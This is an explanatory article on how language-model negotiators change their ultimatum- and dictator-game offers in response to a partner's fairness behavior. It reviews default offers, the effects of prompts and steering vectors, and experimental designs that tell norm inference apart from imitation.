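# How language-model negotiators adjust their offers to a partner's fairness behavior

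## What does it mean for a negotiator to adjust to a partner's sense of fairness?

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment for two players. The proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the responder accepts or rejects the suggestion. If the responder accepts, both get the suggested amounts. Otherwise, both get nothing. Economists have run the game with people since around 1980, and more recently researchers have given one or both roles to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

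Suppose two players divide $10 in each of two rounds. In the first round, the proposer offers $3, the responder refuses, and both get nothing. What the proposer should offer next depends on why the responder refused. If the responder turns down anything under $4, offering $4 makes sense. If the responder thinks only equal shares are fair, $4 will fail too. A responder who would have taken $3 in a single game might refuse it here to get a better offer in the second round, in which case offering $3 again might work.

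A study of a language model as proposer has to establish whether its offers change when the partner behaves differently, and why they change. The model may have inferred the rule the partner applies, or it may be copying a number, conceding because an offer was refused, or defaulting to an even split. Why they change is much harder to establish, because several of these processes could produce the same $5 offer.

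### What a proposer can learn from each game

In ultimatum games, proposers typically offer more than the smallest possible sum and responders refuse some positive offers, which would not happen if players cared only about their own money. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Kuilen (2004), in *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments*, pooled 75 results and found an average offer (the share of the total that goes to the other player) of 40%, with responders refusing 16% of offers. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, report an average offer of 37% in the first published experiment, from 1982. A week later, with experienced players, the average fell to 32%, and responders turned down 5 of 21 offers.

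Strategic adjustment means offering what the partner will accept because doing so earns more, without adopting the partner's standard of fairness. Each reply helps the proposer do this by giving a bound on the responder's acceptance threshold, the smallest offer that this responder accepts. A refusal of $3, for example, puts the threshold above $3. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky quotes acceptance rates from one study with $10 at stake: 96% for an offer of $5, 79% for $4 and 45% for $3. Against a stranger from that group, offering $5 earns the proposer $4.80 on average and offering $4 earns $4.74. If each responder has a fixed threshold, one who has just refused $3 belongs to the 55% who hold out for more. About 62% of those would take $4 and 93% would take $5, so offering $4 now earns $3.71 on average and offering $5 earns $4.64. Even a proposer with no interest in fairness should therefore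 skip $4 and offer an even split.

Some experimenters ask for the responder's threshold directly instead of guessing it. In the prompts of *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), a model in the responder's role outputs a single whole number, the least it will accept out of $100. This method assumes that a responder who accepts one offer would accept every higher one. Güth and Kocher (2013) report in their survey, *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, that most people do behave this way, but that a few reject offers of more than half.

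In the dictator game, the proposer divides the money and the other player can't refuse the split, as they could in the ultimatum game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) puts typical human offers at 20 to 30% in the dictator game, compared with 40 to 50% in the ultimatum game. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, use that gap to separate motives. Dictators have no rejection to avoid, so if the same player offers more in the ultimatum game, the extra is probably meant to avoid rejection.

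A dictator learns nothing about what the recipient would have refused. Güth and Kocher complain that in many of these experiments the recipient cannot respond at all. They prefer a version in which the recipient can turn down the gift and the dictator is told, but keeps its own share regardless. This design is well suited to testing a language model because the recipient can show disapproval without changing the dictator's payoff. If the players swap roles between rounds, a dictator can also see what its partner gives.

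In the trust game, the first player sends some of its money to the second, the experimenter multiplies that amount (usually by three), and the second player decides how much to send back. The first player learns how its partner shares when the partner controls the split, but this may be a poor guide to what the partner would accept from someone else. Güth and Kocher note that in ultimatum experiments where people play both roles, some would reject their own offer, and others offer more than the minimum they would accept.

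In repeated split games, the players claim shares at the same time in each round. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, built two of these games for language models. In Split No-Comm, the players claim hats, books and balls, each kind worth either 1 or 10 to a given player. If the claims don't exceed what is available, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise both claims are scaled down in proportion, so with 10 hats and claims of 8 and 7, the players get about 5.3 and 4.7. Neither player can refuse the split, and a player who claims 5 hats when its partner claims all 10 gets only about 3.3, while the partner gets 6.7. Each player sees the other's claim before the next round. The second game, Trust-and-Split, uses coins whose value to each player depends on a private hand of rock-paper-scissors. The players exchange messages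 before they claim, so a partner can say what it considers fair as well as show it through its claims.

### Why people turn money down

*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes rejection in the ultimatum game as costly punishment, in which responders give up some of their own payoff to enforce a fairness norm. A norm here is a rule of division that players expect one another to follow and are willing to punish others for breaking.

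The best-known mathematical account comes from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*. They assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them at least as much when they are the ones behind. If player *i* gets $x_i$ and player *j* gets $x_j$, then *i*'s utility is

$$U_i = x_i - \alpha_i \max(x_j - x_i,\, 0) - \beta_i \max(x_i - x_j,\, 0)$$

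where α is the weight on being behind (envy, roughly) and β the weight on being ahead (guilt).

Set the total to 1 and let the responder's share *s* be at most one half. The proposer keeps 1 − *s*, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2*s*, and accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). Refusing leaves both players with nothing and no gap between them, which is worth zero. The responder therefore accepts when *s*(1 + 2α) is at least α, which puts the acceptance threshold at

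$$s' = \frac{\alpha}{1 + 2\alpha}$$

The threshold is 25% for α = 0.5, 33% for α = 1, and 40% for α = 2. It approaches 50% as α grows but never reaches it, so under this model everyone accepts an even split. The formula can also be used to infer α from a responder's choices. A responder who refuses $3 of $10 has an α of at least 0.75, and one who then accepts $4 has an α of at most 2. To fit the ultimatum results, Fehr and Schmidt suppose that 30% of people accept anything, 30% require at least a quarter, 30% at least a third, and the remaining 10% at least 44%.

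The proposer's own β determines whether the partner's threshold affects its offers. Each dollar the proposer gives away costs it a dollar and narrows the gap by two, so a proposer with β above 0.5 prefers an even split, whoever the partner is. A proposer with β below 0.5 who knows the partner's α offers only the partner's threshold, so its offers vary from partner to partner. A proposer that always offers 50% may therefore have learned nothing about its partners, or it may have understood them and preferred equality anyway. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates β from a model's average ultimatum offer, which is similarly ambiguous because a proposer worried about rejection will also offer more.

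A person's threshold for accepting an offer isn't fixed, though. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) found that people reject identical offers at different rates depending on what else the proposer could have offered. In Yudkowsky's example, responders become far more likely to accept $2 when the experimenter forbids higher offers. A utility function that depends only on the final payoffs can't account for this.

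The capped game also illustrates norm inference, which means working out the partner's rule well enough to predict its response in a new situation. A proposer that has learned only that the partner rejects offers under $4 will expect it to reject $2 under the cap, while one that has understood that the partner punishes stinginess will expect it to accept.

Acceptances can also mislead. Yudkowsky proposes a responder that regards $5 as the fair share but accepts $4 about 83% of the time. A proposer that offers $4 then earns slightly under $5 on average, so it gains nothing by offering less, and two players whose ideas of fairness differ slightly still usually reach a deal. A proposer that sees one offer of $4 accepted would be wrong to conclude that this partner considers $4 fair.

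When bargaining is repeated, a responder may refuse an offer to get better ones later, which has little to do with fairness. *Information Bargaining* (2025) cites an evolutionary model from 2000 in which fairness can evolve if proposers know which deals a responder accepted in the past. A reputation for being hard to please is then worth money, even to a responder with an α of zero. Fehr and Schmidt prefer data from the last round partly for this reason, because a refusal in that round can't influence later offers. Most of the interesting evidence on adjustment comes from earlier rounds, where this problem is harder to avoid.

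### Fairness principles that disagree

The discussion so far treats equal shares as the fair outcome, but equal division is only one of several fairness principles. A fairness principle is a rule for choosing one of the possible divisions. Suppose two parties can settle on any of three deals, and both get nothing if talks fail.

| Payoffs | Sum | Product | Smaller payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 12 | 20 | 2 |
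| (7, 4) | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| (5, 5) | 10 | 25 | 5 |

Someone who wants the largest total picks (10, 2). The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, is (7, 4). An egalitarian, who wants the smaller payoff to be as large as possible, picks (5, 5). Talks can collapse even if neither side is greedy, because it is true both that (10, 2) creates the most value and that it leaves one side with a sixth of it.

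This disagreement is hard to see when two people simply divide cash. Every split of $10 has the same sum, and an even split maximizes both the product and the smaller payoff. So a model that learns to offer a partner $5 reveals almost nothing about which principle it attributes to that partner. An experimenter can tell the principles apart by making each dollar worth more to one player than to the other. In one of the dictator prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, the model has $100, and the other player receives $4 for every dollar the model gives away. The largest total then requires giving away all $100, the largest product requires giving $50, and equal payoffs require giving only $20, which leaves both players with $80.

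In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) warned that separate companies could train AI negotiators on incompatible bargaining norms, and that these systems would then miss deals both companies wanted. As a remedy, they proposed norm-adaptive policies, which can follow different fairness principles depending on the partner.

### Adjusting without retraining

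A language model's offers can change in two different ways. One is training, which changes the model's weights, the (typically billions of) numbers that determine how it responds to a text. These changes carry over to the next game. Piche and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning, which makes moves that have earned reward more likely. When each model learned only from its own reward, the models gradually began to play greedily.

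In in-context adjustment, the model's next offer depends on its prompt and conversation history, which contain the rules, the earlier offers and the partner's replies. The model's weights don't change, so deleting the history removes the adjustment. Measuring the adjustment requires a baseline, called the default offer, which is what the model offers when it has no information about the partner.

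The effects of training and in-context adjustment can be hard to separate in practice. Piche and colleagues trained models to cooperate while punishing greedy partners. They point out that the result, once training ends, is a regular language model that acts on what it observes. Its readiness to retaliate came from training, but whether it retaliates in a given round depends on the history in its context. Only this dependence on the history is in-context adjustment.

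In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) gave an early demonstration that context alone can shift a model's economic behavior, in this case its gambling choices. Telling GPT-4 to be averse to risk or to losses did not change its choices reliably, but a single worked example in the prompt did. They also varied the order of the answers in the example to make sure that GPT-4 wasn't just copying them. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but a negotiator shown a history of offers might likewise just copy them.

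A simple rule is enough to produce offers that follow a partner. In the repeated game of *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* (2026), the players choose only between high (an even split) and low, and each reacts only to the other's last move. If the proposer matches the responder's last demand, the responder does the opposite of the proposer's last offer, and both start high, then the demand drops to low in the second round and the offer drops to low in the third. The proposer only needs to remember the responder's last demand to do this, but an experimenter who saw only its offers could not tell it from a proposer that understood why the demands were changing.

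## What do language models offer before they know anything about the partner?

People offer strangers about 40% in the ultimatum game, but language models have no common default. Their average offers range from under 5% to over 90%, depending on the model and the prompt. Rewording the prompt can shift a single model's average offer across most of that range, even when the new wording gives no information about the partner's idea of fairness.

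### Six models, four stakes

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had six models play a one-shot ultimatum game for $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000. The model either decided for itself or advised a user, and the responder was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 to 100 times and cleared the context between runs. In separate prompts, they asked each model for the smallest share it would accept as responder.

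| Model | Average offer | Effect of a tenfold larger stake on the offer | Smallest share accepted as responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | none | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 23.2% | +5.7 points | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B) | 33.1% | −5.1 points | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 44.1% | −9.3 points | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 points | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 67.9% | −13.2 points | 36.3% |

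Araujo and Uhlig describe three modes of play. In "Spock mode", named after the Star Trek character, a model maximizes its own payoff by offering close to nothing and accepting almost anything. In "human mode" it offers something near an even split and refuses low offers. In "altruistic mode" it gives away well over half. A model can switch between modes when the prompt changes. Llama 3.3 gives another AI about 92% of $10 when it plays for itself, and about 20% when it advises a user. Telling the DeepSeek model that the responder is a person raises its offer by 27 percentage points on average, while the same change lowers Gemma's by 24.

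Within one version of the prompt, most of the models repeat themselves closely. The stake and the types of player together explain 84% to 94% of the variation in offers for four of the six. (GPT-5 mini and Mistral are less predictable.)

Altruistic offers may be limited to older models. The two Llamas and Mistral, released in 2023 and 2024, give away far more than half, while the three models from 2025 give away between 7.5% and 33% on average. But six models are weak evidence for a trend, and five of them are small enough that Araujo and Uhlig ran them on a laptop.

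In the explanations that accompany offers of 90%, the usual reason is the risk of refusal. Many recommend a generous split as the safe choice because the responder's threshold is unknown. Mistral, advising a person who faces an AI, suggests keeping $1 and offering $9. In the abstract of a revised version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig list as one of three main results that these seemingly altruistic offers reflect acceptance risk. Offering $9 makes little strategic sense, because almost everyone accepts half and the extra $4 barely reduces the risk of refusal. Araujo and Uhlig also warn that a model's stated reasons don't reliably show what produced the offer.

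### What the proposers give up

To put a price on these offers, Araujo and Uhlig compare what the proposer earns with the most it could have earned. If the responder's threshold is *t* and the proposer offers *x*, the forgone share of the attainable payoff is

$$\frac{x - t}{1 - t} \quad \text{if } x \ge t, \qquad \text{and } 100\% \text{ if } x < t.$$

The most a proposer can keep depends on the smallest share the responder will accept. This threshold is assumed to be 25% for a person and, for an AI responder, the model's own average threshold in the same situation. A proposer that offers a person half therefore keeps 50% when it could have kept 75%, forgoing a third of the attainable payoff.

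By this measure, Llama 3.3 playing for itself forgoes about 96% against either an AI or a person, almost entirely by offering too much. GPT-5 mini forgoes 8% against an AI and 60% against a person, mostly by offering too little. Its average offer to people is about 18%, so most of the loss must come from offers under 25%, which the calculation counts as refused. The DeepSeek model forgoes 100% when it advises a person who faces an AI, because it recommends offering around 10%, which is less than it would itself accept in the AI's place.

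So the finding that models earn less than they could covers two errors, and only one of them is excess generosity. The size of the excess also depends on the assumed 25%. The responders in the previous section's $10 game were stricter, and an even split was about the best offer to make them in a single round.

Polachek and colleagues tested larger models with instructions from an earlier experiment in India, where people had offered 19% on average. The instructions explain that a responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so the proposer should offer the minimum. Among the models from 2025, GPT-5.1 still offered 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 38% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 37%, while Claude Opus 4.1 offered 20%, Kimi K1.5 6% and DeepSeek-R1 4%. No model in this group averaged more than half. This fits the suspicion about the altruistic mode, although the instructions also push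 offers down.

These offers may partly reflect published experiments. Araujo and Uhlig considered a "Parrot Mode", in which a model copies results from the literature, and concluded from the models' stated reasons that it plays little or no role. But Polachek and colleagues reproduce a reasoning trace in which DeepSeek-R1, with 20 rupees to divide, cites the tendency of proposers in experiments to offer 30% to 40% and considers offering 5 to 8 rupees. Using the literature this way is sensible when the partner is a stranger, but it means that a human-looking first offer needn't involve any judgment about the particular responder.

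### How far wording moves the default

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (*Benevolent Dictators?*, 2025) looked for a default that stays the same when the task is reworded. They wrote ten neutral wordings of the same dictator task and gave each to eight models ten times. They repeated this under eight system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One was empty, three were very short, and four were long prompts from the DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini chatbots.

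Most of the models usually split the money evenly under every prompt, even though the recipient couldn't refuse. The short system prompts changed little, but the long DeepSeek and Grok prompts each made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to 50% in every condition. Gemini 2.0 Flash was erratic, and gave away far more when the prompt used "BTC" for the currency than when it used "Bitcoin". Some of this noise may come from the scoring, because each model also had to extract the final split from its own free-text answer.

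Assigning a personality has a much larger effect. In *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025) gave 17 open models a character on a five-step scale, from someone who puts fairness above personal gain to someone who ruthlessly exploits others. The proposer had €40 and could either split it evenly or keep €32. The share of even splits fell from 91% for the kindest character to 17% for the most selfish. Among human proposers, whose personality was measured with a questionnaire, it fell from 90% to 34%. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.2 to 0.8 barely changed the average.

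This result mostly shows that the models follow instructions, since the most selfish description nearly determines the answer. Because there were only two options, we can't tell whether a mildly selfish character would have offered 40%. Ferraz and colleagues also report that the models made fair offers 53% of the time, compared with 81% for people, but the 53% combines all the assigned personalities, so it isn't the models' default rate.

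Newer models may follow such instructions less uniformly. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) assigned greedy or selfless beliefs to four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, in a small test with ten games per condition. Proposers assigned selfless beliefs should have kept no more than 30%, but they did not consistently do so.

The language of the negotiation can also affect first offers. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, told four models to bargain only in Hindi, Gujarati or Punjabi and compared them with an English baseline. First offers averaged 43.3% in English, 45.1% in Hindi, 43.2% in Gujarati and 38.0% in Punjabi. Punjabi offers stayed lowest when the researchers reworded the instruction and when they wrote it in the target language. The gap is real but modest compared with the variation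 within each language, where offers had a standard deviation of 11 to 15 points. All four models predate 2025, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

A default offer depends on both the model and the prompt, so a baseline measured with one prompt can't be used for another. Suppose a researcher measures the default offer to an unnamed AI and then introduces a human partner with a history of refusals. If the DeepSeek model's offer rose by 27 points, the word "person" might account for the whole increase, rather than the history of refusals.

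### Changing the default from the inside

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* traces the default to activity inside Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers began with two dictator-game prompts that differed only in whether they called the model a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. The model gave away 49.1% when called generous, 22.1% when called selfish, and 46.4% when the prompt used neither word, so its default was close to its generous behavior.

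As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite these activations as a combination of a small number of "features" from a very large dictionary. Many features correspond to a recognizable idea. If **h** stands for the activations at the last word of the prompt and **d**ᵢ for the direction of feature *i*, its score is

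$$A_i = (\mathbf{h}_{\text{generous}} - \mathbf{h}_{\text{selfish}}) \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$$

A large score means the feature accounts for much of the difference between the two prompts. The researchers kept features whose score had the same sign across eight rewordings, then took the top 2,048, about 0.02% of the dictionary.

To test whether these features affect giving or merely accompany it, they ran the generous prompt while overwriting selected features with their values from the selfish run. Most of the effect came from one group of features that is more active on reasoning problems than on quick judgments. Overwriting this group cut giving by 10.3 points, over a third of the 27-point gap between the two prompts. Overwriting a random group of the same size, drawn from the unclassified features, cut giving by 0.6 points.

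The researchers then combined the differences into a single steering vector. Under the neutral prompt, adding this vector to the model's activations moved giving toward an even split, and subtracting it moved giving toward zero. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* reports that the same vector, without refitting, also shifted ultimatum offers in the expected direction. It gives averages only for the trust game, where the amount sent rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with the vector added and fell to 2.8% with it subtracted.

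The carry-over suggests that part of this model's ultimatum offer comes from a general willingness to share, whether or not the partner can refuse. "Altruism" may be the wrong name for it, because adding the vector also raised the smallest offer the model would accept as responder, whereas a pure altruist would accept less. A preference for equal shares would explain both changes, but so would a tendency to favor the number 50. The researchers' word list for labeling fairness features includes "50" and "half". When they applied the vector to three arithmetic puzzles, the changes were negligible. This rules out a shift in all numerical answers, but the vector could still push the model toward 50 when the task is to divide 100.

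Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024, and larger models may work differently. The experiment also didn't show the model any partner behavior, so we don't know whether a partner's refusal would act on the same features as the word "generous". This would be fairly easy to test.

### Why an even opening offer yields little information

In the Fehr–Schmidt model, every responder accepts an even split, so a proposer learns nothing about a responder's threshold by offering 50%. Real responders occasionally refuse an even split, so their replies are slightly more informative. In the $10 game from the previous section, 96% of responders accept $5 and 79% accept $4, so an acceptance of $5 rules out only 4% of responders. On average, the reply to a $5 offer provides 0.24 bits of information and the reply to a $4 offer provides 0.74, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

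In a single round, the proposer can't use what it learns from the response, and $5 is marginally the better offer. With two rounds and a responder whose threshold stays fixed, offering $5 twice earns $9.60 on average. The proposer does better by opening with $4, then repeating it if the responder accepts or moving to $5 after a refusal. This strategy earns $12 from the 79% who accept $4 and $5 from the 17% who accept only the higher offer, for an average of $10.33.

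A model that offers 50% in every round never tests whether its partner would accept less, so it gives up some of its own payoff. This doesn't show that the model can't learn from a refusal, because it may have a strong default offer that has never been refused.

Differences in default offers also distort comparisons between models. Most people will refuse an opening offer near 8%, like GPT-5 mini's, which gives that model a reason to raise it, while a model that opens at 45%, like GPT-5.1, will rarely be refused. If the first model changes its offers more over ten rounds, the different starting points could be the entire explanation. An experimenter can reduce this problem by fixing the opening offer for every model, or by scripting a responder that refuses each model's usual split, since a responder with a threshold of 40% puts no pressure on a model that starts at 50%.

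## How can an experiment tell norm inference from imitation?

An experimenter can write the first few rounds into the prompt so that every model starts from the same history, regardless of its default offer. Suppose the total is $10 in each round. The partner proposes first and gives the model $4. The roles then switch. The model offers $3, which the partner refuses, and then $4, which the partner accepts. The experiment begins with the next offer, the first that the model chooses for itself.

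If the model offers $4, it may have worked out what the partner considers fair. But several simpler processes also lead to $4.

### Six explanations for the next offer

The model may drift back to its default offer. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran 12 models on a single consumer graphics card, and six of them offered between 49% and 51% on average in the ultimatum game. After offering $3 and then $4 out of $10, a model with that default would offer $5 next. Anyone who saw only those three offers would take them for steady concession.

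Another possibility is anchoring, in which a number already in the conversation pulls the next one toward it. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) varied a seller's opening price for a camera between $520 and $550, and the higher opening generally led to a higher final price. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had models bargain with copies of themselves over 100 sales. The opening and final prices had a correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These correlations are weaker evidence of anchoring than they look, because Ríos and colleagues rescaled both prices using the same two valuations, and sellers tended to open at 50 or another multiple of 5, whatever the item had cost them. With that rescaling, a model that opened and settled at 50 in every game would produce a perfect correlation without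 any anchoring.

In the scripted history, a model that anchors on the last number would offer about $4, and a model that copies the partner's move would offer $4, because the partner gave $4. Both behaviors are surface imitation, which means repeating numbers, wording or moves from the history without representing the rule behind them.

A model could also add a dollar after each refusal and repeat any offer that succeeds. This rule again gives $4, and the model needs no idea of a threshold to follow it. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* reports that smaller models, such as GPT-4o mini, sometimes reverse their concessions. A single increase after a single refusal could therefore be noise.

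To adjust strategically, a negotiator must estimate the lowest offer its partner will accept. In *The Social Ultimatum Game*, Chang, Levinboim and Maheswaran describe a simple agent that keeps a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate of this amount for each partner. When a partner refuses an offer, the agent raises the lower bound to that offer and moves its estimate toward the upper bound. When a partner accepts, the agent lowers the upper bound and moves its estimate toward the lower bound. Suppose the agent starts with bounds of $0 and $5 and an estimate of $3, and moves its estimate halfway each time. If the partner refuses $3, the agent raises its estimate to $4 and offers that. If the partner accepts, the estimate falls to $3.50, which the agent rounds up, so it offers $4 again.

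Finally, the model may infer that the partner expects at least 40% and adopt this as the right way to divide money. Inferring a norm and adopting it are separate steps, because a strategic proposer may understand the partner's norm but follow it only while the partner can refuse the offer.

| Explanation | Next offer from $10 | Offer from $20 | Least it accepts from $10 | Gift from $10 as dictator |
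|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift to a 50% default | $5 | $10 | its usual threshold | its usual gift |
| Anchoring on the last number | about $4 | about $4 | about $4 | about $4 |
| Copying the partner's move | $4 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Raise after rejection | $4 | $4, more after a refusal | its usual threshold | $4 |
| Strategic adjustment | $4 | $8 | any positive amount | $0 |
| Norm inferred and adopted | $4 | $8 | $4 | $4 |

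The row for strategic adjustment assumes that the model maximizes only its own money, treats the partner's threshold as a share of the total, and expects no further rounds after the dictator gift or the decision to accept. No single column distinguishes the last row from all the others, so an experiment needs at least two of these tests.

### What one refusal and one acceptance reveal

Bayes' rule gives the best estimate a proposer could make from the two replies. Suppose the partner's threshold is 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50%, each equally likely at first, and the partner gives the wrong reply 10% of the time. Leaving aside the partner's own gift, the probability of a threshold *t* is then

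$$P(t \mid \text{replies}) \propto P(\text{refuse } 30\% \mid t) \times P(\text{accept } 40\% \mid t)$$

A partner with a threshold of 40% replies correctly both times with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Each of the other four thresholds requires one correct reply and one mistake, which has probability 0.09. The five numbers add up to 1.17, so the probability of a 40% threshold is 0.81/1.17, or about 0.69, and each of the other thresholds has a probability of about 0.08.

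With 100 to divide, the partner will accept an offer of 40 with probability 0.84, which earns the proposer about 50 on average. An offer of 30 succeeds only 28% of the time and earns about 20 on average. An offer of 50 succeeds unless the partner makes a mistake, and earns 45 on average. Offering 40 again is therefore the best choice. However, if the partner made mistakes 20% of the time, the probability that the partner's threshold is 40% would be only 0.50.

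The best offer is different after the refusal alone. Thresholds of 40% and 50% are then equally likely, at 0.43 each. Offering 50 earns 45 on average. Offering 40 earns only about 33, but it shows whether the partner would accept 40, which the proposer could use in later rounds. Under these assumptions, that information makes up for the lower earnings only if at least four more rounds follow. An experimenter therefore shouldn't score a jump from 30% to 50% in a short game as a failure to find the partner's threshold.

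The calculation doesn't explain why the partner has this threshold. "At least 40% of the total" and "at least $4" fit the replies equally well. In Kleiman Weiner's (2017) formal account of how people might solve this harder problem, a learner infers from a few noisy choices how much weight others place on abstract principles.

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) had a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. One partner copied the model's previous move and another always defected. These partners behave identically while both players keep defecting, and the model increasingly mistook the first for the second as such rounds accumulated. Against a partner who moved at random, the model identified the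 strategy only 26% of the time but gave the best move an average probability of 0.87, so a good move doesn't show that a model has correctly identified its partner's strategy.

### Moving the same partner to a new situation

Transfer tests put the model in a situation where the rule behind the partner's replies and the numbers in the history lead to different offers. The easiest test is to double the total from $10 to $20. A model that copies earlier offers should repeat $4, while one that applies the same 40% share should offer $8.

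A model that repeats $4 may have understood the partner correctly, because the partner may want a fixed $4. An offer of $8 is also ambiguous, because even a proposer that leans toward the fixed-money rule may offer $8 to be safe. If the two rules are equally likely and the partner makes mistakes 10% of the time, offering $8 earns $10.80 on average and offering $4 earns $8. A proposer has to be about 72% sure of the fixed-money rule before $4 becomes the better offer.

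Showing the model the partner's replies at two totals before testing it on a third removes most of this ambiguity. The partner could also refuse $5 from $15 and accept $6. With $25 to divide, the share rule then gives an offer of $10. The model might still reach $10 by continuing an arithmetic pattern, without any notion that the partner considers a smaller offer unfair.

In a role-reversal test, the model becomes the responder and states the least it will accept. If it has adopted a 40% norm, it should refuse $30 even in a single final round, where refusing can't win it a better offer later. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* contains suitable prompts.

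But the model may refuse $30 from any partner, so the experimenter needs to know its threshold from before the game. A change in the threshold isn't conclusive either. The agent in *The Social Ultimatum Game* moves its own threshold toward the offers it receives. If it starts by requiring $5, receives $3 and adjusts at the same rate as before, it will require only $4 next time. It has only averaged two numbers, though it appears to have adopted a new standard. A model that doesn't change its threshold may still have understood the partner's norm and chosen not to follow it.

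Suppose a partner has insisted on 40% and the game then changes to a dictator game, where the partner cannot reject an offer. A purely strategic proposer should give nothing, and one that has adopted the partner's norm should still give 40%. But many models give a stranger about half anyway, so the size of the gift means little by itself. A better design compares gifts between two groups of conversations, one with a partner who had accepted 20% and one with a partner who had insisted on 40%. If the gifts differ, something has carried over, but it could be either the norm or the number 20 or 40 still in the prompt. Changing the total at the same time as the game helps separate these explanations, because the same percentage then gives a different amount.

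If a model's offers in the dictator game do not follow the partner's fairness norm, this suggests that the model has not adopted the norm, but it may still have inferred it. A strategic proposer may correctly predict which offers the partner would have refused and disregard them because the partner can no longer refuse. To measure inference, an experimenter can ask the model to predict the partner's next reply, although a model can predict correctly and then make an offer that ignores the prediction.

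Another option is to change how many points a responder gets for refusing. Bin Tareaf gave model responders 40 points out of 100 whenever they refused. Refusing was then the better choice for any offer under 40, whereas a responder following the usual human habit would accept anything above about a third. Only offers between 30 and 40 distinguish these two behaviors. Models playing against themselves rarely made such offers, so Bin Tareaf gave every responder the same fixed schedule of offers from 10 to 50.

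Only one of the 12 models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, put its threshold in the right place. It was also the only one with reasoning training. Refusing was worth 40 points, but Qwen3-32B refused offers only up to 30 and gave up 7 and 3 points by accepting 33 and 37. Qwen3-8B accepted even 10. To test a proposer in the same way, an experimenter could announce that the partner now gets $4 after a refusal and check whether the model raises its offers. An increase would suggest that the model takes the partner's incentives into account. It wouldn't show whether the model attributes a fairness norm to the partner, because a partner who cares only about money would also hold out for more.

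Unequal contributions can distinguish between norms. In the examples so far, neither player contributed to the $10. Suppose each player puts in $5 and the partner accepts $4. The partner may want 40% of any total, or may want back at least 80% of its own contribution. If the partner now puts in $7.50 and the model $2.50, the first rule gives $4 and the second gives $6. But nothing in the history favors either rule, so the model's choice shows only which one it assumed. The test has to show the model one unequal case, such as the partner refusing $4 after contributing $6, and then measure its offers in another. Even then, a model that offers more may have learned proportional sharing in training and may be applying it to every partner. Repeating the test with a partner who ignores contributions would detect this.

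An experimenter can also give the partner habits that have nothing to do with fairness. The partner might add a cent to each offer it makes, giving $4.01, while accepting $4.00 from the model. A model that starts offering $4.01 is copying at least part of what it sees. But a cent costs almost nothing, so the model might copy it while also understanding the threshold. Not copying the cent isn't evidence of inference, because a model following the raise-after-rejection rule would also leave it out. A model that understands the partner has more reason to leave out a more expensive habit, such as throwing away 50 cents before each reply.

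Psychologists call copying needless steps over-imitation, and language models may do it too. In *Enactment of Third-Party Punishment by 4-Year-Olds*, an adult demonstrated a punishment in a pretend world of dolls. The children had a strong tendency to imitate faithfully, but when the adult punished the wrong doll, they usually punished the one that had behaved badly instead. A similar test for a negotiator would have the partner accept $4 several times and then refuse $6 once. A model that has inferred a 40% minimum should treat the refusal as a slip and keep offering $4, while a model that just raises its offer after a rejection would offer $7.

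In the last test, the model watches its partner deal with a third party. The model has made no offers, so it can't repeat one that worked or raise one that failed. *Outraged AI* (2025) gives language models a punishment game that would suit this test. One player splits money with another, and a third can pay to punish the splitter. The third player loses nothing from an unfair split, so punishment is better evidence of norm enforcement than a refusal in the ultimatum game, where the responder is also a victim.

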